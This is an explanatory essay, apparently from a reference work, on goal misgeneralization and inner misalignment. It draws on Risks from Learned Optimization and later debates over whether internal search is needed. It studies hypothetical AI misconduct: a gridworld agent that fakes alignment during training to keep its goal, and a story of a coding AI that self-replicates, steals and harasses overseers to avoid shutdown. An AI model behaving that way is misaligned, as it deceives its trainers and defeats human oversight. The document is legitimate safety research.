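# Goal misgeneralization as an argument for inner misalignment that does not assume internal search

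## Background: trained systems, unintended goals and the case for catastrophe

In AI safety research, inner misalignment is one way a machine learning system can come to pursue a goal its developers never wanted. The developers choose a sound measure of success and the system learns to score well on it, but in a new setting it pursues a different goal. Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) gave the first full account of the problem in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*. They tied it to trained systems that search through possible actions and rank them by an objective of their own. Later researchers dropped that condition. They trained agents that kept their skills in unfamiliar settings but used them for the wrong end, named this goal misgeneralization, and counted it as inner misalignment regardless of what went on inside the agent. Both groups worried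 that a far more capable system with the same fault could take control away from people.

### How training selects a system

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, that determine its behaviour. Developers do not set these numbers by hand. A training algorithm makes repeated small adjustments to them to raise a score, called the base objective. For an agent, which is a system that takes actions in an environment, the base objective is usually the total reward the agent collects.

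The score normally depends only on the network's outputs on the training data, not on how the network produces them. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) points out that two settings of the parameters can therefore both score well in training but produce different outputs on later data. The score gives no reason to prefer either setting. Which one training produces depends on chance, such as the random initial values of the parameters, and on the network's inductive biases, which are its built-in tendencies towards some solutions (often simpler ones) over others.

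Hubinger and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that learns to find its way through mazes in which every door is red. The base objective gives 1 if the agent reaches a door and 0 otherwise. In these mazes, a rule that gives 1 for reaching anything red produces the same scores. If the agent is then placed in mazes with blue doors and with red objects that are not doors, it may head for the doors, head for the red objects with its maze-running skill intact, or get lost. Nobody can tell which from the training record, because the two rules give the same score in every run, and more runs in the same mazes would not change that.

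The change from red doors to blue ones is a distribution shift, a difference between the situations in training and those after it. "Reach something red" is a proxy goal. Pursuing it earned a high score in training because it coincided there with the intended goal. The maze is a thought experiment, but Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) later ran a similar experiment in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow line, usually chose a yellow gem over a red line.

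The ambiguity can persist even where the training data contain a clue. In another example from Hubinger and colleagues, pressing a button turns on a lamp ten seconds later, nothing else turns it on, and the agent earns reward when the lamp is lit. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp. But an agent that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight both press the button as often as they can, and training selects agents by their behavior. Correct labels do not resolve the ambiguity either. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) considers a system trained on labels that are always right, and leaves open whether it will predict the correct label or the label a human engineer would give, since both policies are optimal in training.

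The proxy also doesn't have to match the intended goal perfectly. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* for a mouse-and-cheese sort of problem, where the cheese usually lies in the same corner of the maze and "go to the corner" is the proxy. If the total reward is scaled to run from 0 to 1 and the two goals conflict in a share α of training mazes, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 1 in each of those mazes and nothing in the others, so its average score is at most α below the best possible. Real training only gets within a small margin ε of the optimum, so it can settle on this mouse if α is no larger than ε. If the goals then conflict in a share β of the mazes after training, and the mouse loses more than C each time, its average loss exceeds βC. The theorem shows that training *can* produce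 such a mouse, but not how often it will, which depends on inductive biases that the theorem doesn't cover.

### Two ways to fail in a new situation

An agent in an unfamiliar maze can fail by blundering into walls or by walking straight to a red vase instead of the intended goal. Both failures score zero on the base objective, so a single scale of robustness would rank them together. *2-D Robustness* (Mikulik, 2019) proposed two scales, one for whether a system's capabilities carry over to new situations and one for whether its objective does. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano had made much the same distinction in 2018, between benign and malign failures. The two kinds of failure are now called capability misgeneralization, where a system stops acting competently, and goal misgeneralization, where it stays competent but pursues an unintended goal.

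Mikulik thought goal misgeneralization was more dangerous than a failure of capability, and so did most later writers. While an incompetent system causes accidents, Langosco and colleagues point out that a competent one with the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad states. A sufficiently capable system might also hinder people who try to shut it down. More robustness is therefore not always better, and Mikulik suggests that for some systems, total confusion in a new situation would be preferable to competent pursuit of the wrong goal.

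The usual remedy, making the system more competent, can make goal misgeneralization worse. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with two learned parts, one that predicts what each action leads to and one that estimates how good the result would be. Better predictions should make the agent blunder less, but they also make it more effective at getting the wrong thing if its estimates of what is good are off.

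The distinction is not entirely clear-cut. Mikulik admits that there is no obvious way to measure either scale, and a commenter on the note raised a harder problem. If an observer assumes that an agent plans perfectly when it actually plans badly, the reward they infer from its behavior will differ from the one it was using, so a lack of skill can look like a strange goal. The same commenter thought that extra evidence, such as the results of retraining the system a little, often settles the matter in practice.

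*The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) measures how consistent language models' errors are. Hägele and colleagues gave models released in 2025 the same questions and coding tasks at least 30 times and split the errors by the formula error = bias² + variance. Bias is the part of the error that recurs from try to try, as it would if the model consistently pursued the wrong objective. Variance is the part that changes. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of variance became. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were as erratic as those of smaller models or more so, though that last trend was noisy. Hägele and colleagues expect future failures to look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a misaligned goal. This is a fair reason not to treat goal misgeneralization as the normal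 way for AI to go wrong, but a weaker reason to dismiss it, because the measure only works on tasks with a known right answer, and a recurring wrong answer to an exam question need not come from a goal.

### Outer and inner misalignment

A system can also pursue the wrong thing because the score was wrong. Ngo and colleagues recount an experiment in which human raters rewarded a simulated claw for grabbing a ball. The claw learned to hover between the ball and the camera so that it only seemed to grip the ball, and the raters rewarded it. This is outer misalignment, a gap between what the developers want and the base objective. Inner misalignment is a gap between the base objective and what the system goes on to pursue, as with the agent in the red-door mazes, which learned from a faultless score. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) makes the same distinction under the names goal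 misspecification and goal misgeneralisation.

The literature is divided on what "the system goes on to pursue" means. Hubinger and colleagues take it to involve internal search, in which a trained system compares possible actions or plans by an objective represented within it. They call a system that does this a mesa-optimizer, and the objective its search uses the mesa-objective. Inner misalignment in the strict sense is a mismatch between the mesa-objective and the base objective. Hubinger and colleagues singled out search chiefly because it lets a system find good actions in situations it has never met.

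Shah and colleagues compare the base objective with the objective that best describes what the system does. Their definition does not require the system to have an internal representation of a goal or a "desire" to pursue one. A system that meets the definition is inner misaligned in the broad sense, meaning that it was trained on a correct objective but competently pursues a different one, whatever its internal workings.

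An agent can be misaligned in either the broad or the strict sense without being misaligned in the other. Suppose the maze agent has only a set of habits for avoiding walls and turning towards red. When it goes to a red vase, it is misaligned in the broad sense but not in the strict one, because it has no mesa-objective. Now suppose a second agent plans routes to red things, but every red thing it has seen so far was a door. It is already misaligned in the strict sense, even though it has behaved perfectly so far.

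Writers do not always distinguish inner misalignment from goal misgeneralization. *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety* (2025), a survey, describes inner alignment as whether a system in operation achieves its training objectives, and credits Hubinger and colleagues with the precise definition. *AI Deception* (2025), another survey, says that in goal misgeneralization an AI "develops internal objectives" at odds with human intent. It cites Shah and colleagues, whose definition does not require internal objectives. Ngo and colleagues take an intermediate position. They define the inner alignment problem in terms of internally represented goals, but allow these to be implicit in a network's weights, as long as the system consistently chooses what to do by predicting whether it will lead to outcomes it favours.

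### From a wrong goal to a catastrophe

Nobody loses sleep over an agent that walks up to red vases. The fear is about much more capable systems, and the case for it comes down to four steps:

1. The system has a wrong goal.
2. It pursues that goal competently in new situations.
3. It seeks power over people.
4. It avoids correction until it is too late.

Shah and colleagues tell a story in which a company trains an AI to write changes to software, which human programmers accept by clicking a button marked "merge". The AI ends up with the goal of getting people to click the button. For a long time the best way to do that is to write useful code, so nobody notices the goal. From reading the internet, the AI learns that it is a neural network and that its overseers would shut it down if it misbehaved. Once it is confident that its overseers won't notice, it hacks into other computers to run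 copies of itself, steals billions of dollars, bribes people to click and harasses anyone who tries to stop it. Shah and colleagues call the story quite implausible as written, but say they know of no concrete technical reason that rules out such a catastrophe.

The step from unintended goals to seeking power rests on instrumental convergence, the thesis that resources, survival and power help with a wide range of final goals. Even a machine that only fetches coffee has to keep running until it delivers the coffee. Ngo and colleagues are mainly concerned with broadly scoped goals, which apply over long periods or on a large scale, because the coffee machine no longer needs to keep running after the delivery. The last step often takes the form of deceptive alignment, in which a system behaves well in training because doing so serves a different goal it holds. Hubinger and colleagues think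 this requires the system to have an objective that extends beyond the next change to its parameters, to have some idea of what training selects for, and to expect the threat of modification to end.

Many people do not accept the whole argument. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, examines a longer version by Joe Carlsmith and objects that a wrong goal may be only slightly wrong, such as valuing green tea a little too much. He also objects that a system would not necessarily seek power just because power would be useful to it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but he would not rob a bank, because he cares about other things too. The argument needs systems that would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, and he thinks no known example of goal misgeneralization comes close to showing that. The *International AI Safety Report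 2026* records wide disagreement among experts about how likely a loss of control is. It also lists conditions outside the four steps, since a system with a harmful propensity still needs sufficient capabilities and a deployment that gives it the access to do damage.

A system seeks power or avoids correction because of what doing so will lead to later. A mesa-optimizer that looks far enough ahead chooses actions this way, but a system known only from its behaviour in a few new situations may or may not. If behaviour alone supports the first step of the argument, it is therefore unclear whether the other three still follow.

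## What internal search contributes to the 2019 argument

Much of the 2019 case for danger depends on the hypothesis that training might produce an internal search.

### The definition of an optimizer

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it searches internally through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score highly on an objective "explicitly represented within the system". Planning algorithms meet this definition, and so do training algorithms, because they search through settings of a network's parameters. A mesa-optimizer is an optimizer that training has produced. A network that classifies images is generally not a mesa-optimizer, even though training has optimized it to make few errors.

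"Risks from Learned Optimization" uses a bottle cap as its standard example of a non-optimizer. A cap reliably keeps water in a bottle, but it does not compare ways of doing so. Its designer did that, by searching through possible tools for one that would work. Someone who judged the cap only by its results might still conclude that holding water was its objective. Whether something is an optimizer therefore depends on the algorithm it runs, and its inputs and outputs are not enough to determine this.

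Hubinger explained this choice in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. He wanted to be able to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer. The answer depends on inductive biases, which favour some networks over others for internal properties such as how simple their algorithms are. If "optimizer" only means something that behaves as if it had a goal, the term does not specify any particular algorithm, so nobody can say whether training would favour one. The host, Daniel Filan, objected that training selects mostly on behaviour, so behaviour should be easier to predict. Hubinger agreed that training selects this way but thought it was the source of the problem, because a network that searches and a network made of heuristics (rules of thumb) can behave identically in training and very differently afterwards.

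That is a good reason to care about internals, but it is not specific to search. Two networks that both run on heuristics could also behave the same way in training and differently later. Hubinger and colleagues needed a separate argument for expecting search.

### When training would produce a search

Training can tune heuristics that pick good actions, or it can produce a network that searches for good actions each time it runs. In tic-tac-toe a few simple rules give perfect play, so a network doesn't have to learn to search. Chess and Go have far too many positions for such rules, and the best programs of the time used a hand-built tree search, which looks ahead through possible moves and replies. Hubinger and colleagues thought that a network trained to play chess well without a hand-built search would plausibly have to learn something similar.

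They put the general point in a small model. It measures optimization in bits, one for each halving of the set of possible policies (a policy is a rule for choosing actions). Training has P bits to spend on N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. It costs f(x) bits to produce a network that can do x bits of search on the spot. Training spreads what is left evenly, so each kind of situation gets a total of

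(P − f(x)) / N + x

The model assumes that training settles on the amount of search, x, that makes this total largest. One more bit of search adds 1 to the total and subtracts the training needed to produce that bit, divided by N, the number of kinds of situation. With 10 kinds, the extra bit is worth having if it takes fewer than 10 bits of training, and with a million kinds the limit rises to a million bits. Varied environments therefore favour search. "Risks from Learned Optimization" calls this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. The result depends heavily on the situations being separate, because if one policy could serve thousands of them, training would not have to be divided among so many.

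The other main argument in *Risks from Learned Optimization* is about simplicity. A general method for solving mazes has a shorter description than a list of every turn in one very long maze, so a training process that strongly favours short descriptions might produce a general maze-solver from that maze alone. Search is also more likely if the network is large, has memory, or is trained in an environment with people, since a network that models human planning might use the same machinery to do its own planning. Narrow tasks and penalties on running time make search less likely. Training may also fail to find a useful search algorithm, because it improves a network in small steps and part of a search algorithm may be no better than none.

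The 2019 argument was about future systems. Hubinger and colleagues were sure that the systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, but they said it would be hard to tell whether a given network was a mesa-optimizer. Two years later, Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that he had no idea how often trained networks are mesa-optimizers, and guessed that most were not.

### An objective with a definite meaning

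If training does produce a search, the system has a definite goal, the mesa-objective. The behavioural objective, by contrast, has to be inferred from the system's behaviour. Hubinger and colleagues define it as what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, an ideal method for inferring a reward from actions, would recover. Almost anything has a behavioural objective in this sense. A bottle cap perfectly maximizes an objective that gives 1 for doing what the cap does and 0 for anything else, but that objective doesn't help predict what the cap will do next.

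The same problem can arise with trained systems. OpenAI Five, a team of programs that played the video game Dota 2 at roughly professional level, looked as if it was trying to win. Hubinger guessed in the AXRP interview that it was mostly a "grab bag of heuristics" that training had selected for winning, without a very coherent objective inside. He thought people could go wrong by concluding that a system really is trying to win because it was trained to win and appears to be trying.

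With search in the picture, Hubinger and colleagues can also write down exactly where inner misalignment gets in:

θ* = arg max_θ E[O_base(π_θ)], where π_θ = arg max_π E[O_mesa(π | θ)]

Here θ stands for the network's parameters and π_θ for the policy they produce. On the left, training selects the parameters whose policy scores best on the base objective. On the right, the network selects the policy that scores best on its own objective, O_mesa. O_mesa does not appear on the left because training scores only the policy. The formula is idealized because it assumes that the network finds the best possible policy for its objective. But if a network does not search, nothing in it corresponds to the right side of the formula, and there is no second objective to compare with the first.

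### Coherent behaviour in new situations

Search also gives a reason to expect a model to stay skilled while pursuing the wrong goal, the combination that makes inner misalignment dangerous. Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer to keep pursuing its mesa-objective under distribution shift because it computes its behaviour directly from that objective. A search can immediately work out a new action in a new situation, where heuristics tuned to old situations may stop making sense.

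Internal search also makes it possible to separate a system's objective from its beliefs. One example in the 2019 paper is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the total amount of stuff in existence. The robot wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt, so it cleans well and scores highly. If it later learns that the dirt only ends up somewhere else, it stops cleaning. Its behaviour changes because its belief has changed, while its objective stays the same.

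*Risks from Learned Optimization* uses biological evolution as its main illustration. Evolution roughly selects organisms for how well they spread their genes. Plants get by on responses that evolution tuned in advance. Humans plan, so they can do things evolution never selected for, such as building computers, and they can also work against evolution's objective by deciding not to have children. Co-author Vladimir Mikulik adds in *Utility ≠ Reward* (2019) that if people cared about replication itself, donating sperm and eggs would be far more common.

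Hubinger and colleagues say in a footnote that evolution is more complicated than this and that they do not expect the analogy to hold up under intense scrutiny. They offer it as an illustration and, to some extent, an existence proof, which seems about right. If humans count as mesa-optimizers, which critics later disputed, they show that selecting for one thing can produce a capable planner that pursues another. But one case does not show how often this happens, and evolution works quite differently from machine learning. Hubinger said on the AXRP podcast that humans were not the example he would want people to think of first.

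In the same interview, Filan posed a harder test of whether search matters. He imagined a giant table that lists an action for every situation and always takes the same action as a mesa-optimizer. The table would not search for anything, but it would presumably be just as big a problem. Hubinger did not say the table would be safe. He answered that training is very unlikely to produce it, because it would need entries for situations that never came up in training. So the argument from coherence is about what training is likely to produce. Search is a compact way for a system to be competent in situations it has never encountered, and training is more likely to find something compact.

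### Extreme actions

A mesa-optimizer may also take what Hubinger and colleagues call "extremal actions outside the scope of its intended behavior". Suppose a cleaning robot's objective is the amount of dust in its vacuum cleaner. In training, the easiest way to get dust is to vacuum the floor. In someone's home, the robot finds that the soil in a potted plant is a better source, so it vacuums the plant. A robot that only had habits for moving over floors would be unlikely to do this, but the robot that searches does it because soil scores higher than carpet and its objective doesn't penalize ruining the plant. Another robot, whose objective is the number of times it sweeps a dusty floor, scatters the dust so that it can sweep it up again.

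This danger does not depend on inner misalignment. If the base objective is slightly wrong, a system that has learned it faithfully and searches for ways to maximize it could do harm that heuristics trained on the same objective would not. Hubinger and colleagues therefore suggest that if developers could stop mesa-optimizers from arising, they might not have to solve every part of outer alignment either. But they say only that a system without search might stop short of harmful extremes, and they give no argument that it would.

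Search does not always lead to extremes, either. A chess program searches very hard but only moves chess pieces. The 2019 paper is particularly concerned with a search and an objective that both generalize to the real world. In *Utility ≠ Reward*, Mikulik does not think strict maximizing matters much. He would still worry about a system that competently pursued the wrong goal, even if it did not always take the best available action.

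### Deceptive alignment

Hubinger and colleagues illustrate the argument for deceptive alignment with a small example. An agent moves around a three-by-three grid. Training rewards it for reaching corner A, but its mesa-objective is to reach corner B in as many runs as possible. There are five runs, and only the first two are training. If the agent goes to B in either of those, training permanently changes its objective to A. Going to B immediately therefore gets it there only once, while going to A in both training runs preserves its objective and lets it reach B in the remaining three. If the agent knows all this and compares the two plans, it will do what training rewards until training ends.

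Hubinger and colleagues set three conditions for deceptive alignment, and only the word "mesa-optimizer" in them refers to search. One condition is that the system has a goal that outlasts changes to its parameters. Without such a goal, the agent has no reason to care how training changes it, so it pursues its own goal at the first opportunity. Hubinger and colleagues say it is not clear when training would encourage a lasting goal, and think it most plausible where the task requires planning across runs. Hubinger later suggested on the AXRP podcast that lasting goals might arise by default. If a network has learned to collect red things and then discovers that other runs contain more of them, it would need an extra distinction to ignore those, and training never gave it a reason to learn one. He called this argument very hand-wavy. The argument is about how a goal generalizes and depends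 little on search.

Another condition is that the system knows what training is selecting it for, which it could learn from its data. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that forecasts technology stocks and receives information about current AI to help it do so. The last condition is that the system expects, rightly or wrongly, that the threat of modification will go away, either because training ends or because of something the system does. A system could hardly discover by trial and error that training will end, so it would have to work this out by reasoning or start with some suspicion that the threat will not last forever. Reasoning that training will end is a separate step from choosing what to do about it, though it may seem closer to search.

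Search matters in the step from the three conditions to deception. An agent could have a lasting goal, know about training and expect it to end, and still go straight to B because it never connected them. In the grid, the agent connects them by comparing one visit to B with three. Internal search would do this. Hubinger and colleagues assumed search from the start, so they could leave aside whether something else could do it too.

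### Something to find and correct

In the argument so far, search has mostly made the problem worse, but it also gives researchers an objective that they could in principle locate, check and correct. Hubinger and colleagues wanted interpretability methods, which help people understand a network's internal workings, to show whether a network is optimizing and for what. Training could then select against dangerous objectives instead of selecting only for good scores. They also considered building the search by hand and training its objective to predict the reward, although the training data would still not determine what that objective favours in new situations. Researchers could also look inside a network that uses a loose collection of heuristics, but it might have no single part that holds the goal.

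In 2019 this was mostly a hope, because the available methods were too crude and researchers who wanted to prove mathematically that a network contained no dangerous optimization had no formal specification of optimization. Even a clearly labelled objective can mislead. On AXRP, Filan described a maze program by an incompetent programmer, in which a variable called "my_utility" stands for the length of the path and a function called "my_maximizer" minimizes it. The program finds the shortest path, but someone who could read only the names would think its goal was the longest. Hubinger agreed that the real objective was the opposite of the labelled one, and said that tools for looking inside networks have to reveal what the parts do.

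A deceptive system would make inspection even harder, because whatever inspects it might have to be better at finding problems than the system is at hiding them. Mikulik still preferred looking inside a system to judging it by its behaviour, and says in *Utility ≠ Reward* that he would want to know what sort of algorithm a powerful system runs before he felt comfortable deploying it.

### The assumption in footnote 7

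Most of these contributions require the search to have a coherent objective, one that pushes the system consistently in the same direction. Hubinger and colleagues write in their seventh footnote that their ultimate worry is optimization towards "some coherent but unsafe objective", and that they assume search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives. They think this assumption is reasonable, but add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient, and that the assumption probably needs further work.

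Finding search inside a network may not show that the network has a coherent objective. It might search by one criterion in one situation and by a conflicting criterion in the next, and it would count as an optimizer both times. Hubinger still had this doubt in 2021, when he told the AXRP podcast that he was fairly confident models would contain search but not sure how far to expect a really coherent objective.

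If a system can pursue a goal without internal search, the 2019 definition might not cover every system that steadily pursues an unsafe goal. Mikulik was already close to this view in *Utility ≠ Reward*, where he cared about a mesa-optimizer's goal-directedness and read "optimiser" as a metaphor.

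## The proposal to drop internal search, and the replies to it

Within a year of the 2019 paper, some readers wanted to keep its warning but drop its account of what happens inside the network. They argued about this with two of the paper's authors until 2021, mostly in blog posts and comments.

### Whether people fit the definition

Matthew Barnett opened the exchange in December 2019 with *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*. The 2019 paper had used humans as its main illustration of a mesa-optimizer, but Barnett thought humans did not meet the paper's definition. People who are walking around, looking for food or doing their jobs mostly don't seem to search through options and rank them by an explicit objective. Barnett guessed that the brain usually considers at most three or four alternatives per decision, which would mean that heuristics have already eliminated most options before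 it starts choosing. He also saw little reason to believe that the brain compares even those few against an explicit objective. Humans are dangerous nonetheless, and he reasoned that if they can be dangerous without being mesa-optimizers, an AI system could be too.

His other example was a small network trained on a maze game with chests and keys, in which going to the nearest key is a good proxy for earning reward. The network might follow the wall until a key comes into view and then move towards it. It would only be applying a rule, though an observer might think it was planning how to collect keys.

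Barnett proposed using the term "malign generalization" instead. He took it from Hjalmar Wijk, who had adapted it from Paul Christiano. The term covers any case where a system trained on one objective does something else after training, and the result is so bad that people would have preferred the system to fail completely. It leaves open how the system works inside.

The computer engineer Wei Dai objected that the attackers of September 11 had surely searched through possible plans for ones that scored well on an objective. Barnett granted that terrorist organizations might deliberate like this, and that someone who listed possible actions in a spreadsheet and picked the cheapest would certainly count, but his claim was about typical human action. Dai also asked why an objective stored in the connections of the brain would not be explicit. Barnett answered that explicit information should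 be easy to extract, and predicted that extracting a coherent reward function from a human brain would be very hard.

Barnett's concession about terrorists weakens his argument more than he acknowledged. The argument depends on people being dangerous without searching, but the people in Dai's example were dangerous because they planned. Another commenter made the same point with three prisoners. Alice thinks only about escape, and she eats and sleeps only because it helps her get out. Carol reads, exercises and makes friends. She would walk through an open door but never looks for one. Bob lives like Carol for 23 hours a day and spends the other hour on escape, watching the guards and thinking up plans in his cell.

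Suppose the prison has five layers of security and each works 90% of the time. If they fail independently, the chance that all five fail is 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000, which is about Carol's chance of getting out. This calculation does not apply to Bob, because he will look for a way to make all five fail at once. Alice will probably find one sooner. But for the prison's architect, Bob is much more like Alice than like Carol, even though he spends 96% of his time as Carol does. The commenter concluded that what matters is whether explicit optimization for a misaligned goal explains any appreciable part of a system's behaviour, even if it does not explain all of it.

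This is a good answer to the argument from humans. A person who plans for an hour a day is doing internal search, so humans are poor evidence that a system can be dangerous without it. But the example also counts against the view of a mesa-optimizer as a single objective with a search attached, since no simple objective would describe Bob's day. Hubinger came close to this position. When a reader asked him in 2020 whether humans were mesa-optimizers, he said they probably were but called them "fairly non-central". He probably would not count a bag of heuristics, unless the heuristics guided some kind of planning.

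### A lander that steers by red ground

Dai had also asked for a realistic case of malign generalization without mesa-optimization. Barnett admitted that he had not argued this point well enough and said there was about a 50% chance he would write a post with detailed examples. He published one in January 2020.

Its main character is what he called a switch-case agent, after the programming statement that runs a different block of code for each value of a variable. The agent takes in an observation, decides which of several states the world is in, carries out the fixed actions for that state and starts again. Barnett imagined training such an agent on Lunar Lander, a simple simulated task in which a spacecraft has to touch down on a landing pad. A landing pad is the ground between two flags, but in training it is also always painted red. The agent might learn these rules:

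| Position of the red ground | Left thruster | Right thruster |
|---|---|---|
| To the left | 45% | 50% |
| To the right | 50% | 45% |
| Directly below | 35% | 35% |

If the red ground is to the left, the right thruster fires a little harder and tips the craft left. Once the craft is above the red ground, both thrusters ease off and it descends. The agent never compares courses of action. If the landing pad is later blue and there is a red crater, the agent will steer competently into the crater.

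The table is best read as a sketch of a longer list, because three rules that ignore speed and tilt would not land a spacecraft. Barnett also did not train the agent. He first called the outcome catastrophic, then conceded that a safe landing in a crater hardly deserves the word. He suggested imagining instead a vehicle that drives into the crater when it should have stopped and waited for instructions.

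Barnett pointed out that the lander correctly detects the red ground, so learning more about the world would not necessarily correct what looks like a mistake about where the pad is. One could equally say that the lander has a different goal from its designers. A commenter replied that this is also a human way of talking, projected onto a machine that may have no such disposition. The commenter seems to be right about an agent this simple, because anyone who knows the thruster settings can already predict everything it will do.

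Hubinger had two replies. The first was that the agent is still an optimizer, with an objective that the switch statement determines. Barnett answered with the example of a person instructed to become a doctor if a coin lands heads and a lawyer if it lands tails. One could invent an objective for this person, such as the probability of being a doctor in worlds with heads and a lawyer in worlds with tails, but it would be simpler to state the instructions. In the same way, one could say that a calculator maximizes the probability of printing whatever its source code makes it print. Hubinger still thought piecewise objectives were reasonable and natural.

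Barnett has the stronger argument about the lander in the table. The lander contains no search, so nothing inside it could use a piecewise objective. Assigning it one anyway would be like calling a bottle cap an optimizer because it keeps water in the bottle, which *Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) rejects.

Hubinger's other reply is harder to answer. He agreed that people could construct simple agents that keep their skills but lose the intended objective. But he thought an agent would need optimization to have capabilities "robust enough to pose a serious risk", though he was pretty uncertain. The lander example doesn't refute this. The lander works in the new setting only because almost nothing has changed except the paint. If there were a tall rock between it and the crater, none of its rules would apply, and it would probably crash.

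### Search in the subroutines

Barnett expected the objection that only simple agents work like this. He imagined an agent with the same outer loop and a vast array of subroutines, including one that proves any given theorem and one that computes the fastest route to Paris. He saw no fundamental limit to how competent it could become. Since some of the subroutines could run powerful searches, agents built around search would have no obvious advantage over it. But the agent could still go wrong if the outer loop misjudged the situation and responded badly.

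A commenter objected that computing a route to Paris already involves search, and wrote a program with the same structure. It cries if it is in pain, walks forward grinning if it sees an attractive mate, and otherwise searches for the action it expects to produce the most grandchildren. The commenter thought the first two rules made no meaningful difference to whether the program was an optimizer. Barnett explained that he had not meant to exclude search from the subroutines, only to deny that a misaligned search had to cause the failure. The commenter then withdrew the objection.

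Whether Barnett is right depends on what the outer loop does. Suppose the lander's loop calls a route planner and gives it the nearest red ground as its destination. The planner then ranks routes by how well they reach red ground. This is an internal search with the wrong objective, so the agent is misaligned in the strict sense. Hubinger's description of an objective set by a switch statement fits this case well.

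Now suppose that the subroutine plans the softest possible landing on whatever is directly below, and the loop starts it whenever the ground below is red. The search has an unobjectionable objective and achieves it, but the agent still lands in the crater because the loop started the search in the wrong place. In this case, as Barnett said, the failure does not come from a misaligned search.

But this agent does use internal search. One of its subroutines searches, which is why it can land softly on terrain it has never met. Hubinger made the same point about switch-case agents with more complicated branches. The loop itself still does not plan, so it would not work out that it should stop somebody who started to repaint the crater. Barnett therefore showed that the wrong goal and the search can be in different parts of a system, but not that a system could be dangerous with no search at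 all.

It can also be hard to say where a search happens. One commenter gave the example of ants, which may or may not search individually but carry out a kind of search as a colony. Sometimes this goes wrong and the ants march in a circle, called a death spiral, which would be hard to predict from their basic pattern of behaviour. A network might likewise carry out something like a search without having a distinct part that does it.

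The participants also disagreed about whether training would produce large switch-case agents. The commenter who wrote the grandchildren program asked why humans had evolved to search over actions if bundles of heuristics work equally well in complex environments. The researcher John Wentworth later gave a more forceful version of the 2019 paper's argument from simplicity, which *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* quotes and disputes. Wentworth thought the argument could probably rule out a policy made of many computations that each apply in certain situations. Rohin Shah, who later led the 2022 paper on goal misgeneralization, generally agreed with Barnett that powerful agents could follow heuristics instead of searching, but noted in his newsletter that people with other intuitions had not found the post convincing. Neither side had examined a trained network, so both relied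 mostly on intuition.

### Mikulik's two claims

Vladimir Mikulik, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, sympathized with Barnett. In the comments on *Is the term mesa optimizer too narrow?*, he said that the paper's analysis would have benefited from a broader view of what causes malign generalization. He also separated two claims that the word "mesa-optimization" had combined. He was happy to drop the first, "Optimisers", which holds that optimization is a good description of the agents that training produces. He wanted to keep the second, "Mesa≠Base", which had always been the main point for him. It holds that, whatever the right description is, the agents' own goals will in general differ from the reward that selected them.

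"Mesa≠Base" is a more specific description than Barnett's malign generalization, which does not mention goals. Barnett preferred to describe the problem without theory until researchers understood it better, because a wrong model leads to wrong conclusions about why things happen. Mikulik agreed with the principle and thought that talk of optimization assumed too much, but he considered talk of goals acceptable. He also thought goals were more than a way of interpreting behaviour, since neuroscientists can study the brain processes that play the part of goals, and people experience their own motivations directly.

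Shah joined the discussion with a list of three things that people might be worried about:

- **Most general:** the system generalizes in some harmful way, of whatever kind.
- **Middle:** it generalizes harmfully, it makes sense to call it goal-directed, and its goal differs from the base objective.
- **Most specific:** it contains an explicit search algorithm, an explicit model of the world and an explicit utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome.

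In the middle case, Shah interpreted the goal using the intentional stance, the philosopher Daniel Dennett's term for predicting a system by treating it as having beliefs and goals. This was the case he worried about, and he wanted researchers to test their proposed solutions against it. He thought most readers of the 2019 paper came away worried about the most specific case instead. Mikulik basically agreed, and admitted that he usually meant the middle case when he said "mesa-optimiser", though strictly speaking he shouldn't.

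Alice, with her single obsession, is close to the most specific case, and Bob is in the middle. The lander with three rules fits the most general case, if its landing is harmful at all. One could call the lander goal-directed, but the label would make little difference.

Shah's argument for risk is that an AI system's capabilities might generalize without its objective generalizing. Under the intentional stance, this can be true of a system that is only partly a mesa-optimizer, or not one at all. The argument therefore depends on "Mesa≠Base" but not on "Optimisers".

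Shah thought that advanced AI might well optimize in some sense. AI Impacts' *Conversation with Rohin Shah* reports his rough guess of 70% that artificial general intelligence would be a mesa-optimizer if it arrived within two decades through essentially current techniques. But in the same interview he said that AI systems probably would not divide neatly into an objective function and a model of the world, and he wrote in his newsletter that most powerful systems were very unlikely to be optimizers in the 2019 paper's sense. He seems to have used the word more loosely in the interview. Elsewhere he argued that deep learning needs too much data to master every task separately, so a general intelligence built with it would have to be a trained system that can itself optimize for new tasks. This is a reason to expect flexible competence, but it is little help in predicting what such a system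 would pursue.

Mikulik's distinction makes it much clearer what Barnett's proposal would give up, but does not make the remaining claim easy to defend. "Mesa≠Base" is the claim that a system's goals will differ from its reward. It does not explain why a system without search would have a goal steady enough to cause trouble. The 2019 paper assumed that search would provide this steadiness. Without "Optimisers", some other account of goal-directed behaviour has to explain it.

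### Ordinary generalization failure

In July 2020 another reader of the 2019 paper asked what it added to the well-known fact that machine learning systems can fail outside their training data. The reader thought that, apart from the part about deception, the paper described this ordinary problem. In the example of the mazes where every door is red, a simple image classifier that does no search could also learn to call red things doors, and it would make the same error once the doors were blue. It would still process the new pictures correctly and apply its rule consistently, so in a sense its capabilities would have generalized too.

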